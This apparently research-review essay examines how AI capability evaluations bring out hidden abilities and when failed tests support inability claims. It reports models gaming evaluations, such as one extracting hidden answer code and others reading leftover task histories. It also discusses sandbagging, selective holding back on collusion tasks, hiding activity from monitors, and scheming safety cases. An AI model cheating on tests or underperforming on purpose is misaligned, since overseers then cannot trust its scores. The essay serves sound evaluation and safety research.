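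Opus 4.8 is also the wrong model for testing whether the design works as intended. It already codes well, so handing its coding to the Coder should make little difference. The Coder should help most with a model that has reasonable ideas but programs badly. Testing an older model such as GPT-4o with and without the Coder would show whether it does, much as Hu and Frank checked whether easier formats helped small models more than large ones.

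TasteVal may also be too easy because the Researcher can get a reliable score for each solution it tries, which researchers rarely have in real work. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The lower figures are also slightly unfair to the models, because the experts they were compared with had kept their scores. But if the concern is AI systems that do research without human help, the version without scores is the better test, even though models do worse on it, because working out how to measure progress is part of what the test should measure.

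The scaffold may also have wasted some of the models' time, since a Researcher could sit idle while an experiment ran. In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep working until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by 38%, although the interval was wide enough to include no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely and often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they did limited work to bring out the models' abilities, so even the strongest scores may be too low.

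### Errors that help the model

Mistakes in a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history left over from earlier attempts at the same task. A more prominent example comes from the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into.

UK AISI spent five months building this network, Zero Energy. Its earlier networks had a weak path for models to find, but this one had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that finished. But a mistake in the set-up had given the models extra access at the start, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start.

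How much this matters depends on which steps the models could skip. Each skipped step removes a chance to fail. If a model completes each step of a 20-step attack 90% of the time, it will finish the whole attack 12% of the time. If a mistake in the set-up lets it skip half of the steps, it will succeed 35% of the time. The effect would be larger if the skipped steps were the hard ones.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy. If it had the same head start, the extra access wasn't enough by itself, and the newer models are better at this kind of attack. The best check would be to correct the mistake and run all three models again. Until then, the result is good evidence about an attacker who already has some access to a network, and weaker evidence about one who starts outside it.

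Sol's failures also show that a task can be sound even when a frontier model fails it on every one of many attempts. Anthropic advises that such a task is usually broken. This rule is useful, but it would have made Zero Energy look broken until newer models solved it.

Success was also easier because UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. Switching off the safeguards is a fair way to keep refusals from counting as failures. But the ability to attack a well-guarded company includes avoiding detection, so a test without defenders measures only part of it.

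### Which obstacles cost the most

These are the cases with a figure for each condition:

| What changed | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 5% | 100% |
| Better tools | GPT-4 Turbo, advanced memory corruption | 24% | 76% |
| Less restrictive scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42% | 78% |
| Corrected grading | Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 78% | 95% |
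| 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Best models, cyber time horizon | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| No need to write code | Claude Opus 4.8, TasteVal | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Problems with tools and scaffolds lowered scores the most, but the comparisons in the table aren't a representative sample, because people are much more likely to write about a repair that doubles a score than one that changes nothing. The TasteVal comparison shows the smallest difference, and it is the only one that researchers ran as a routine check on their own method. The average obstacle probably lowers scores much less than the well-known ones.

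Some of these obstacles have shrunk as models have improved. In 2024, the early o1 still struggled with tool calls, but the latest edition of Terminal-Bench reports that the remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the output limit. Missing tools may also matter less. According to Constantin, the models in Zero Energy built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks. People had to do this for GPT-4 Turbo.

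The choice of scaffold may also matter less than it used to. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2, each plus or minus 2.3 points. That 3.3-point gap is far smaller than the 36 points that changing the scaffold seems to have added to Opus 4.5's score. But the Opus 4.5 result came from a different benchmark, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 had just been repaired.

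Token budgets have become a bigger problem with newer models. An older model that got stuck after a million tokens lost nothing when the evaluator stopped it at two million, but a newer one may have been halfway to a solution. An evaluator who found in 2024 that larger budgets made no difference would have been right to keep the smallest one, but that budget would have been far too small two years later. Refusals are also becoming a bigger problem. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data instead of failures.

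A grader that rejects right answers understates a model's capability more as the model gets better. Suppose a grader accepts 82% of right answers, as the one for CORE-Bench seems to have done. A model that is right half the time will score 41%, and grader errors will account for about 15% of its recorded failures. A model that is right 95% of the time will score 78%, and grader errors will account for about 77% of its recorded failures.

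## How evaluators separate fixable failures from real limits

An evaluator can't tell from a 78% score how many of the model's failures the grader caused. Someone has to read the failed runs and decide what went wrong in each. METR's guidelines, published in 2024, were the most thorough early attempt to turn these decisions into a procedure.

### METR's three categories

METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, without making the evaluator carry out every improvement first. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

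| Category | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | The agent stops to wait for a person's approval | Fix it | Fix it and re-run the task, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real failure | The agent misunderstands a technical concept | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Try to fix it without tailoring the fix to these tasks | Treat it as spurious, or leave it if a reasonable fix on the development tasks didn't carry over |

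Evaluators make their improvements on the development tasks and save the test tasks for the end, so that they don't adapt the scaffold to the tasks that produce the score. They can stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all the other major kinds of failure, or once they have dealt with the five biggest kinds if new ones keep appearing.

According to METR, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot a spurious failure, and the failure should keep happening in the same direction. For example, a line in the prompt might correct an agent that always underestimates how many tokens a plan will take, but an agent that guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others is bad at estimating, which METR counts as a real failure. Not knowing today's date is spurious because the evaluator can add the date to every prompt, while needing a hint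 that helps with only one task is a real failure.

The word "real" is a little misleading because METR uses it for any failure without an obvious fix, including those that a better scaffold would prevent. A team of professional hackers might put in the work to build one. METR's categories also don't match the definition of an auxiliary demand, which depends on the threat model. If an agent's browser can't display one unusual website, the obstacle is auxiliary under almost any threat model, but METR would still call it a trade-off because a repair for that site may not help with others.

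METR's guidelines list several warning signs. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six runs of one task, the software may be crashing, the instructions may be ambiguous, or a lucky guess may be enough to score well. Success rates should start near 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest, so a low score on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluator has tailored the agent to the development tasks. If the evaluator's choice of runs to exclude or repeat lowers the total score, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

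Finally, the evaluators explain in writing why each imperfect test run fell short. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR admits that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces large gains within a week, but evaluators don't have to rule that out. Because the declaration covers only what the evaluators know, a team that tried very little could sign it honestly. METR suggests checking it afterwards by having another team try to beat the score.

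METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. In a summary of the same resources, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month. It also warned that misclassified failures could make the final estimate too low or too high.

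### Four failures in one transcript

Suppose an agent works through ten security exercises in one session, each worth a point, and solves six. Of the other four, it refuses one because the exercise asks for a working exploit. On another, a scaffold bug cuts off half of the instructions, so the agent never learns which file to attack. On a third, it misses a security hole because it sees that the program checks the length of its input but doesn't notice that the check comes too late. On the fourth, it runs out of tokens.

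The score depends on which of these failures the evaluator considers spurious and counts as successes:

| Failures counted as spurious | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Refusal | 7 |
| Refusal and missing instructions | 8 |
| Refusal, missing instructions and exhausted budget | 9 |
| All four | 10 |

METR's examples of spurious failures include refusals and truncated instructions, and its examples of real failures include faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept. The score is then 8 or 9, depending on why the agent ran out of tokens. If someone set the token limit too low by mistake, the failure is spurious. If the agent spent its tokens checking every step, the failure is a trade-off, and the evaluator may be able to choose how to treat it. If the agent is bad at judging how many tokens its plans will use, the failure is real. With a capability threshold of 85%, the safety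 decision would depend on this judgement.

Counting the refused exercise as a success also assumes that the agent would have solved it. METR allows this, and it is a cautious choice when a higher score leads to stronger safeguards. But re-running the exercise gives better evidence. Once the evaluator removes the refusal and restores the missing instructions, the agent might solve one exercise and fail the other for ordinary reasons. The score would then be 7, before any credit for the exhausted budget.

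Even the faulty reasoning might be easy to fix. The agent might discover its mistake if the scaffold reminded it to test its conclusions by running the program. Under METR's procedure, the evaluator should try adding this reminder on the development tasks, but should not correct the mistake once it appears in the test.

### What METR does now

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organization's current routine. Staff use a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, for about 1,000 runs. They check whether the agent had enough tokens. Software flags runs that may involve cheating, and several people review them. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The description still refers to spurious failures but doesn't mention trade-offs.

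In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR showed how much removing faulty tasks can change a capability estimate. Its staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven faulty tasks. Some were ambiguous, and others assumed the agent had tools it lacked. Without those tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The horizon for the older GPT-5 rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the faults had hardly affected the comparison between the two models.

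METR called this check "highly biased" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs, so it would have missed faults that let the agent pass. In a separate check for cheating, an automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers decided that 14 of those were real cheating. Marking the 14 as failures had lowered the horizon by about an hour. If METR had accepted them as successes and removed the seven faulty tasks, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the main estimate. METR thought even that horizon was far from concerning.

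METR also looked for signs that it had underestimated the model. It allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which seemed to reduce the model's time horizon to less than an hour. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, though METR did not verify this.

By June 2026, cheating had become a much bigger problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. These are the estimates of its time horizon:

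| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

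METR's standard practice is to count a cheating run as a failure, but this can hide capability, just as counting a refusal as a failure can. The agent didn't do the assigned task, so nobody knows whether it could have. It may also have shown considerable skill at exploiting software, which matters for a cyber threat model even if the test was meant to measure something else. Excluding these runs avoids treating them as evidence of inability, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

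### The UK institute's checklist

METR's guidelines mainly cover what to do about each failure, while UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* focuses more on how to test whether a new prompt, tool or scaffold brings out more of a model's ability. Its checklist requires researchers to choose a suitable baseline, decide what kind of analysis they are doing, run a pilot study and keep information about the test out of the material they use to improve the agent.

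Other items concern what the institute calls craftsmanship. Researchers should fix glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates.

Some evaluators report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. This saves colleagues from repeating experiments and makes a low score easier to interpret. A model that still fails after 30 documented attempts to help it is more likely to lack the ability than one that failed with a single prompt. But those 30 attempts may all have had the same weakness, such as relying on prompts when the model needed fine-tuning.

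The institute also compares its own efforts with what attackers with varying technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power could manage. This helps an evaluator choose which techniques to try, but it doesn't show whether those techniques would find an ability the model has.

### Testing the method on a hidden ability

To find that out, evaluators need a positive control, like the children who took Povinelli's begging test. Password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, can serve as one, as in *The Elicitation Game*. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they could also test each model with the password, they knew how much ability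 there was to recover.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one type of problem often unlocked other types too, even when those types had different passwords.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed the mediocre one but often stayed far below its own known ability. They point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model may be better at a dangerous task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

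When good examples aren't available, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, letting the model produce its own answers and rewarding the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write code. It worked less well on maths problems when the locked model was imitating one that was very bad at maths, because the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. An evaluator could see the same lack of progress in a model with no mathematical ability.

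If an elicitation method fails on a password-locked model, evaluators shouldn't trust it to show that another model lacks an ability. Success is less conclusive, because a password is a simple switch and real obstacles may be more complicated. The locked models had also just been trained in the hidden ability, which may have made it easier to bring back. In a simple artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a lock that had been part of the model's training from the start took two to four times as much data to undo as this kind of lock.

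Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their password-locked models are poorly suited to testing prompts, because the researchers did nothing to make the locks resistant to jailbreaks. Evaluators also can't use a password-locked model to measure how much a better scaffold or set of tools would add.

Positive controls can test other parts of an evaluation too. METR suggested, but didn't require, running its whole procedure on a password-locked model to check that the lock didn't change the final score. It also tested the monitor it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on known examples of cheating by other models, and the monitor caught 95% of them. In earlier work, the monitor caught only 79% of artificial examples of a model reasoning about doing badly on purpose. Evaluators could also test their reviewers by truncating the instructions in a few runs and seeing whether anyone noticed.

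### What quick learning reveals

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had the abilities they were trying to recover. Nobody knows this in advance about an ordinary model, but how quickly it learns gives a clue. According to *Bits That Count*, when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information from a single example can often unlock much of its maximum performance.

Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can be enough for a model to succeed at a task. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the task. A model that can give all three only needs to learn which one the tester wants, which it can do from one example.

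Learning a new skill usually takes more examples because the model has to encounter each part of it. Suppose a skill has 20 parts, and each training example teaches one of them at random. The average number of examples needed to see all 20 is

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72

If the model can perform the whole skill after three examples, it must already have been able to do most of the parts. Real skills don't divide this neatly, but the same reasoning applies.

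*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) counters that high-quality demonstrations may give a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. This objection is more serious when the demonstrations contain the answers being tested. One solved programming puzzle can't contain the solutions to thousands of others, but one good description of how to make a toxin may contain everything the model needs to describe it again. Evaluators should therefore test the model on problems that the demonstrations don't answer.

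Evaluators can also give the same training to a model that they know lacks the skill. If it improves just as quickly, the training is probably teaching the skill. They can also train the model on bad answers, which can't teach it to give good ones. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with answers from the weak model that their locked models were already imitating. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, perhaps because any further training disturbed the lock.

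*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 100 parameters or fewer can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability. But recovering 95% takes thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. Ten thousand parameters can hold 40 kilobytes, about as much as 7,000 words of text, which is enough room for some new knowledge. The argument that the model already had the ability is therefore weaker for the second half of the improvement than for the first.

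Slow learning is not good evidence that an ability was missing. The locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples to recover an ability they already had, possibly because each example contained so little information. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, while a page of code can carry far more.

For an attacker who can fine-tune the model, it hardly matters whether the training reveals an ability or teaches one. If 50 examples are enough, anyone with those examples can produce a dangerous model. The difference matters more when attackers can only send prompts, because the right prompt is much more likely to bring out an ability the model already has than one it hasn't learned.

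### Inferring abilities from many failures

Evaluators can also look for patterns across thousands of questions. If a model fails mostly on questions that require a lot of planning, and passes others that are just as hard in different ways, poor planning is a likely cause. This is similar to how animal researchers vary one condition at a time, but evaluators use statistics to compare questions that already exist.

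*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question's demands on scales from 0 to 5. A model's ability on one scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time when the question's other demands are lower. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues used this approach in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026) to help employers decide which work to give to AI. They had two language models rate more than 19,000 questions, then inferred the abilities of six AI systems from their right and wrong answers. All six were strong in language and factual knowledge but weaker in planning and in reasoning about objects.

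In a simplified version of their method, the chance of success depends on the margin *m*, which is the model's ability minus the demand:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If a task has several demands, the analyst has to decide how to combine the margins. Averaging them assumes that strength on one demand can make up for weakness on another, while using only the lowest margin assumes that the weakest ability sets the limit.

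Suppose every task in a hacking test requires the agent to enter commands at level 2, while the demand for security knowledge varies from 1 to 4. Agent A has a security ability of 4 and a command ability of 1, so it understands the problems but fumbles its tools. Agent B has a security ability of 1 and a command ability of 4. These are their chances of success:

| Security demand | A, lowest margin | B, lowest margin | A or B, average margin |
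|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 27% | 27% | 62% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 27% | 5% | 38% |

If the weakest ability sets the limit, A's score stays flat as the security problems get harder, because its trouble with commands holds it back even on easy ones, while B's score falls. The analyst can therefore tell them apart, unless every task has a security demand of 2, where both score 27%. If strengths make up for weaknesses, A and B have the same chance of success at every level, so adding more of these tasks won't help the analyst tell them apart.

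A task that requires security knowledge but no commands distinguishes A from B under either rule. At a security demand of 2, A succeeds 88% of the time and B 27%. A is more worrying for most cyber threat models, because an attacker can build a scaffold that handles the commands.

Prunty and colleagues used a compromise between the two rules because it recovered the known abilities of 20 simulated agents well. But those agents followed the same rule as the analysis, so the experiment can't show that real tasks work this way. Prunty and colleagues left that question for later research.

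Abilities are also hard to separate when their demands rise together, as they often do in difficult questions, so Prunty and colleagues merged 16 abilities into eight groups. They had already dropped two others because the language models disagreed about how much each question required them. One of the two was attention and inhibitory control. Its absence is unfortunate for research on hidden competence, because poor self-control is a leading explanation for why young children fail tests of things they may understand.

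A single model's results are better evidence of its relative strengths than of its overall level, because raising all of its abilities by the same amount has the same effect on its scores as making the whole test easier. When Prunty and colleagues allowed each simulated agent a different baseline chance of success, they recovered the agents' relative strengths well (a correlation of 0.92) but not their overall levels (0.12). With a shared baseline, the correlation for overall levels rose to 0.98. To compare a model with a capability threshold, an evaluator therefore needs results from other models on the same scale.

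These ratings cover what a question appears to require, so they miss a truncated prompt or a grader that rejects right answers. But a profile can help evaluators find such faults. If it predicts that a model will solve a task 95% of the time and the model fails all six runs, someone should read the transcripts.

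## From a failed test to a claim of inability

Evaluators may still have a low score after they have read the transcripts and fixed every fault they found. A developer who uses that score to justify lighter safeguards is making an inability claim, which is the claim that the model can't do a particular dangerous thing. In full, the argument is:

1. The model failed the test.
2. The test measured the dangerous ability.
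3. No auxiliary demand explains the failure.
4. Nobody likely to misuse the model would get better results from it.
5. Therefore, the model is below the capability threshold.

If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the doubts are independent, the evaluator can be only about 66% sure that all four are true. If any premise is false, the model may still be below the threshold, but the test hasn't shown that it is.

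### What the model failed at

A model that scores zero on a test may still be able to pass it occasionally. If it fails 40 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% (the 95% upper bound). A rate of 1% could be enough for an attacker who can recognise a working exploit, and ruling that out takes about 300 failures in a row.

Strong models may not fail often enough to support a claim of inability. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement may well be right, but METR couldn't have reached it from the scores alone. It had also seen the model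 misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, concentrate on the wrong measures of success.

A model can also look safe because it did nothing. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) describes tests of agents that operate phones, where each action could be safe, unsafe or useless. When the researchers withheld the screenshots in 200 cases, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Among the remaining cases, the unsafe share fell only from about 20% to about 18%, which suggests that the agents had become less able to act but not much more careful.

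The next premise is that the test measured the right ability. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) points out that finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol is different from helping a person whose experiment has failed. A model might miss the planted errors and still help that person, who can describe what went wrong and try its suggestions.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately choose an inability argument that widens this gap. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct arguments, in which evaluators test the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, in which they show that the model lacks a skill the action requires. Indirect arguments are tempting when direct tests are expensive. For example, a realistic test of whether a model can manipulate people needs human participants. But the evaluator then has to show that the skill is necessary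 for the action.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model with goals its developers didn't intend would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. DeepMind then used tests on substitute tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

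*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) looks for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both cases were accidents, so they don't show how easily a saboteur would get away with it. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can pass normal checks and do enormous damage. A model that has to succeed only once may not need to be as stealthy as the best humans, so failing a stealth test is weaker evidence of safety than DeepMind's argument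 requires.

### Other obstacles and other users

An inability claim also has to specify which system is unable. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" meant only the trained network or also its scaffold, tools and long-term memory. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind case, lists this as a serious open objection, because scaffolds, tools and memory might give a model stealth abilities it lacked in the test. Its own version of the case relies mainly on control measures, which limit the harm a model can do even if it tries. It says there are strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether.

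Evaluators often fine-tune a model on human demonstrations to remove an obstacle to its performance, but this can create a new one. Redwood Research notes that a model's best strategy may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to work like a person could make it perform worse, and the evaluator might then take its low score as a sign that even fine-tuning couldn't bring out the ability.

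The claim about likely users is easier to assess, as long as the developer controls access to the model. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled. Both groups can read the same published research, so the contractors should also keep up as methods improve. But no team can stand in for everyone who might modify a model once its weights are public.

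After a model is released, its users also provide evidence about what it can do. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR agreed, partly because of its own later tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

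This lack of reported successes is some evidence of inability when success would be profitable and hard to hide, as it would be for a company that had automated its research. It is much weaker evidence in the case of biological weapons, because someone who got useful help from a model would have every reason to keep quiet about it. In both cases, the evidence comes only after the model is released, so it can't justify the decision to release it.

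### What people can extract and what a model may do by itself

Redwood's comparison of labour and skill applies to what it calls human-bounding elicitation, which puts an upper bound on what a person could get a model to do by prompting it, building a scaffold or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on how dangerously the model might behave on new inputs after release, even if nobody is trying to misuse it. For example, a coding model might put hidden security holes into a company's software even though it never did so in tests.

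A model can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Suppose it deliberately does badly whenever someone asks it to hack. If a good team of evaluators can't get it to do anything dangerous, a less capable team of criminals probably can't either. But the model can still hack, and the evaluators have learned little about whether it might do so on its own initiative when deployed.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* notes that capability tests depend on the model doing its best. Developers can encourage this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they train to comply with every request. According to Redwood, this probably works for a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance also appears during the training, which removes it. It may not work for a model that holds back on only a few important tasks.

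Redwood illustrates this with ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing, with collusion with other models among the test tasks. If the model holds back only on collusion, the five training tasks give the developer no chance to correct this behavior, and the low collusion score looks like inability.

A model that fails only a few tasks on purpose will have odd-looking gaps in its abilities, but if it fails many, training is more likely to remove the habit. This trade-off reassures evaluators only when they know roughly what score to expect. Nobody has a good idea of how well a model should be able to disguise its internal activity from a monitor, so a low score on that task wouldn't look suspicious.

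### What a failure does to the odds

Probabilities show how much a failed test should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Models without it fail the test 99% of the time. Models with it also fail sometimes, because of an auxiliary demand, and we can call this the miss rate. After a failure, the chance that the model is capable is

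(0.30 × miss rate) / (0.30 × miss rate + 0.70 × 0.99)

If capable models fail the test half the time, a model that fails still has an 18% chance of being capable. If they fail only 10% of the time, that chance is 4%. The same failing score is therefore much more reassuring when capable models rarely fail the test.

The starting estimate matters too. These are the chances that remain after a failure:

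| Chance before the test | Capable models fail 50% of the time | Capable models fail 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 80% | 67% | 29% |

An evaluator might start with an 80% probability that a new model is dangerous if the previous model came close to the threshold and the new one is better at everything else. If the new model then fails a good test, the probability is still 29%, and it would be reasonable to suspect the test.

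With the bad test, one failure lowers the estimated chance of capability only from 30% to 18%, while one success raises it from 30% to 96%. An auxiliary demand can stop a capable model from succeeding, but it rarely helps an incapable one. So a single success can prove an ability if the model didn't cheat or find the answer online. A claim of inability, however, has to cover every set of conditions that matters, including those nobody has tried.

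More tests help only if they have different weaknesses. Ten failures on unrelated tests, each with a 50% miss rate, would reduce the 30% estimate to about 0.05%. If one faulty grader rejects the right answers in all ten, the estimate falls only to about 18%, the same as after one failure.

Evaluators don't know the miss rate, but they can roughly estimate it with positive controls. If a procedure reveals the hidden ability in 20 out of 20 password-locked models, its miss rate for such models could still be as high as 14%, which would leave a 6% chance of capability in the example above. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 successful controls. Even then, the figure would apply only to abilities hidden in a similar way.

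### Whether hidden ability is an unfalsifiable excuse

A developer could reasonably complain that critics can always propose one more prompt, tool or training method. Macphail's defence of animal intelligence is open to the same objection. A critic who rejects every failed test because some untried method might have worked isn't offering evidence about the model.

No finite set of tests can establish that a model can't do something under any conditions, so the complaint is right about that claim. But safety decisions need a narrower claim, such as that five skilled people with $100,000 and three months couldn't get a working exploit from the model. To dispute this, a critic has to name an obstacle that those people would overcome and the evaluators didn't.

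Evaluators can also look for diminishing returns. Suppose a model's score after successive rounds of elicitation is 20%, 31%, 36%, 38% and 39%. Each gain is about half the one before, so more work of the same kind will probably take the score to about 40%. This estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of work. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score could have levelled off in this way if evaluators had changed only the prompts, before Project Zero gave it better tools.

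A second team can help to estimate how much the first one missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for tasks. Suppose one team gets a model to solve 20 tasks, another gets it to solve 18, and 15 of the tasks are the same. The estimated number of tasks the model can solve is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24, only one more than the 23 the teams have found between them. If only six tasks were the same, the estimate would be 60, and the teams would have found 32. The method assumes that the teams work independently. If both tend to miss the same tasks, their results will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

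Finally, both sides can agree before the test on what would count as inability. They might decide to treat the model as below the threshold for the next three months if it fails all 300 attempts after two months of expert elicitation, and if the same procedure succeeds on 20 password-locked models. They should also agree on what would reopen the question, such as a much better scaffold or a single confirmed success. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly wrote that it should have explained what behaviour would invalidate it, because DeepMind was actively trying to improve some of the abilities that would undermine its argument.

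*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) criticises AI companies for not making standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A developer who says only that a model seems unlikely to be dangerous is therefore as hard to refute as a critic who says it might be hiding something.

### Safety margins

Even a careful evaluation can only test a model with today's methods. Developers can allow for this by requiring stronger safeguards at a measured score somewhat below the level they consider dangerous.

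One figure that could guide the size of the margin is that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more training compute. AISI cites it without naming the research, but it closely matches Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as giving it tools or having it choose among many answers. For each one, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain:

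gain = compute needed to reach the improved score without the technique / compute actually used

Davidson and colleagues' examples include Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. They estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so the fine-tuning improved Toolformer's results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

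Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques gave a gain of more than 5 and some gave more than 20, so the phrase "five to twenty times" wrongly suggests a ceiling. Many of the estimates were only lower limits. One combination of cleaner training data and voting among answers gave a gain of over 2,000 on two maths benchmarks, while fine-tuning models to follow instructions made no difference on many language benchmarks. The researchers ran no experiments themselves and had little confidence in any individual estimate.

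The figure is also three years old. Developers now train models to use tools and reason step by step before evaluation, so those techniques should add less than they did to GPT-3, but newer models gain more from large token budgets. Although the 2023 figure is good evidence that a margin should exist, it is a poor guide to how large that margin should be for a current model.

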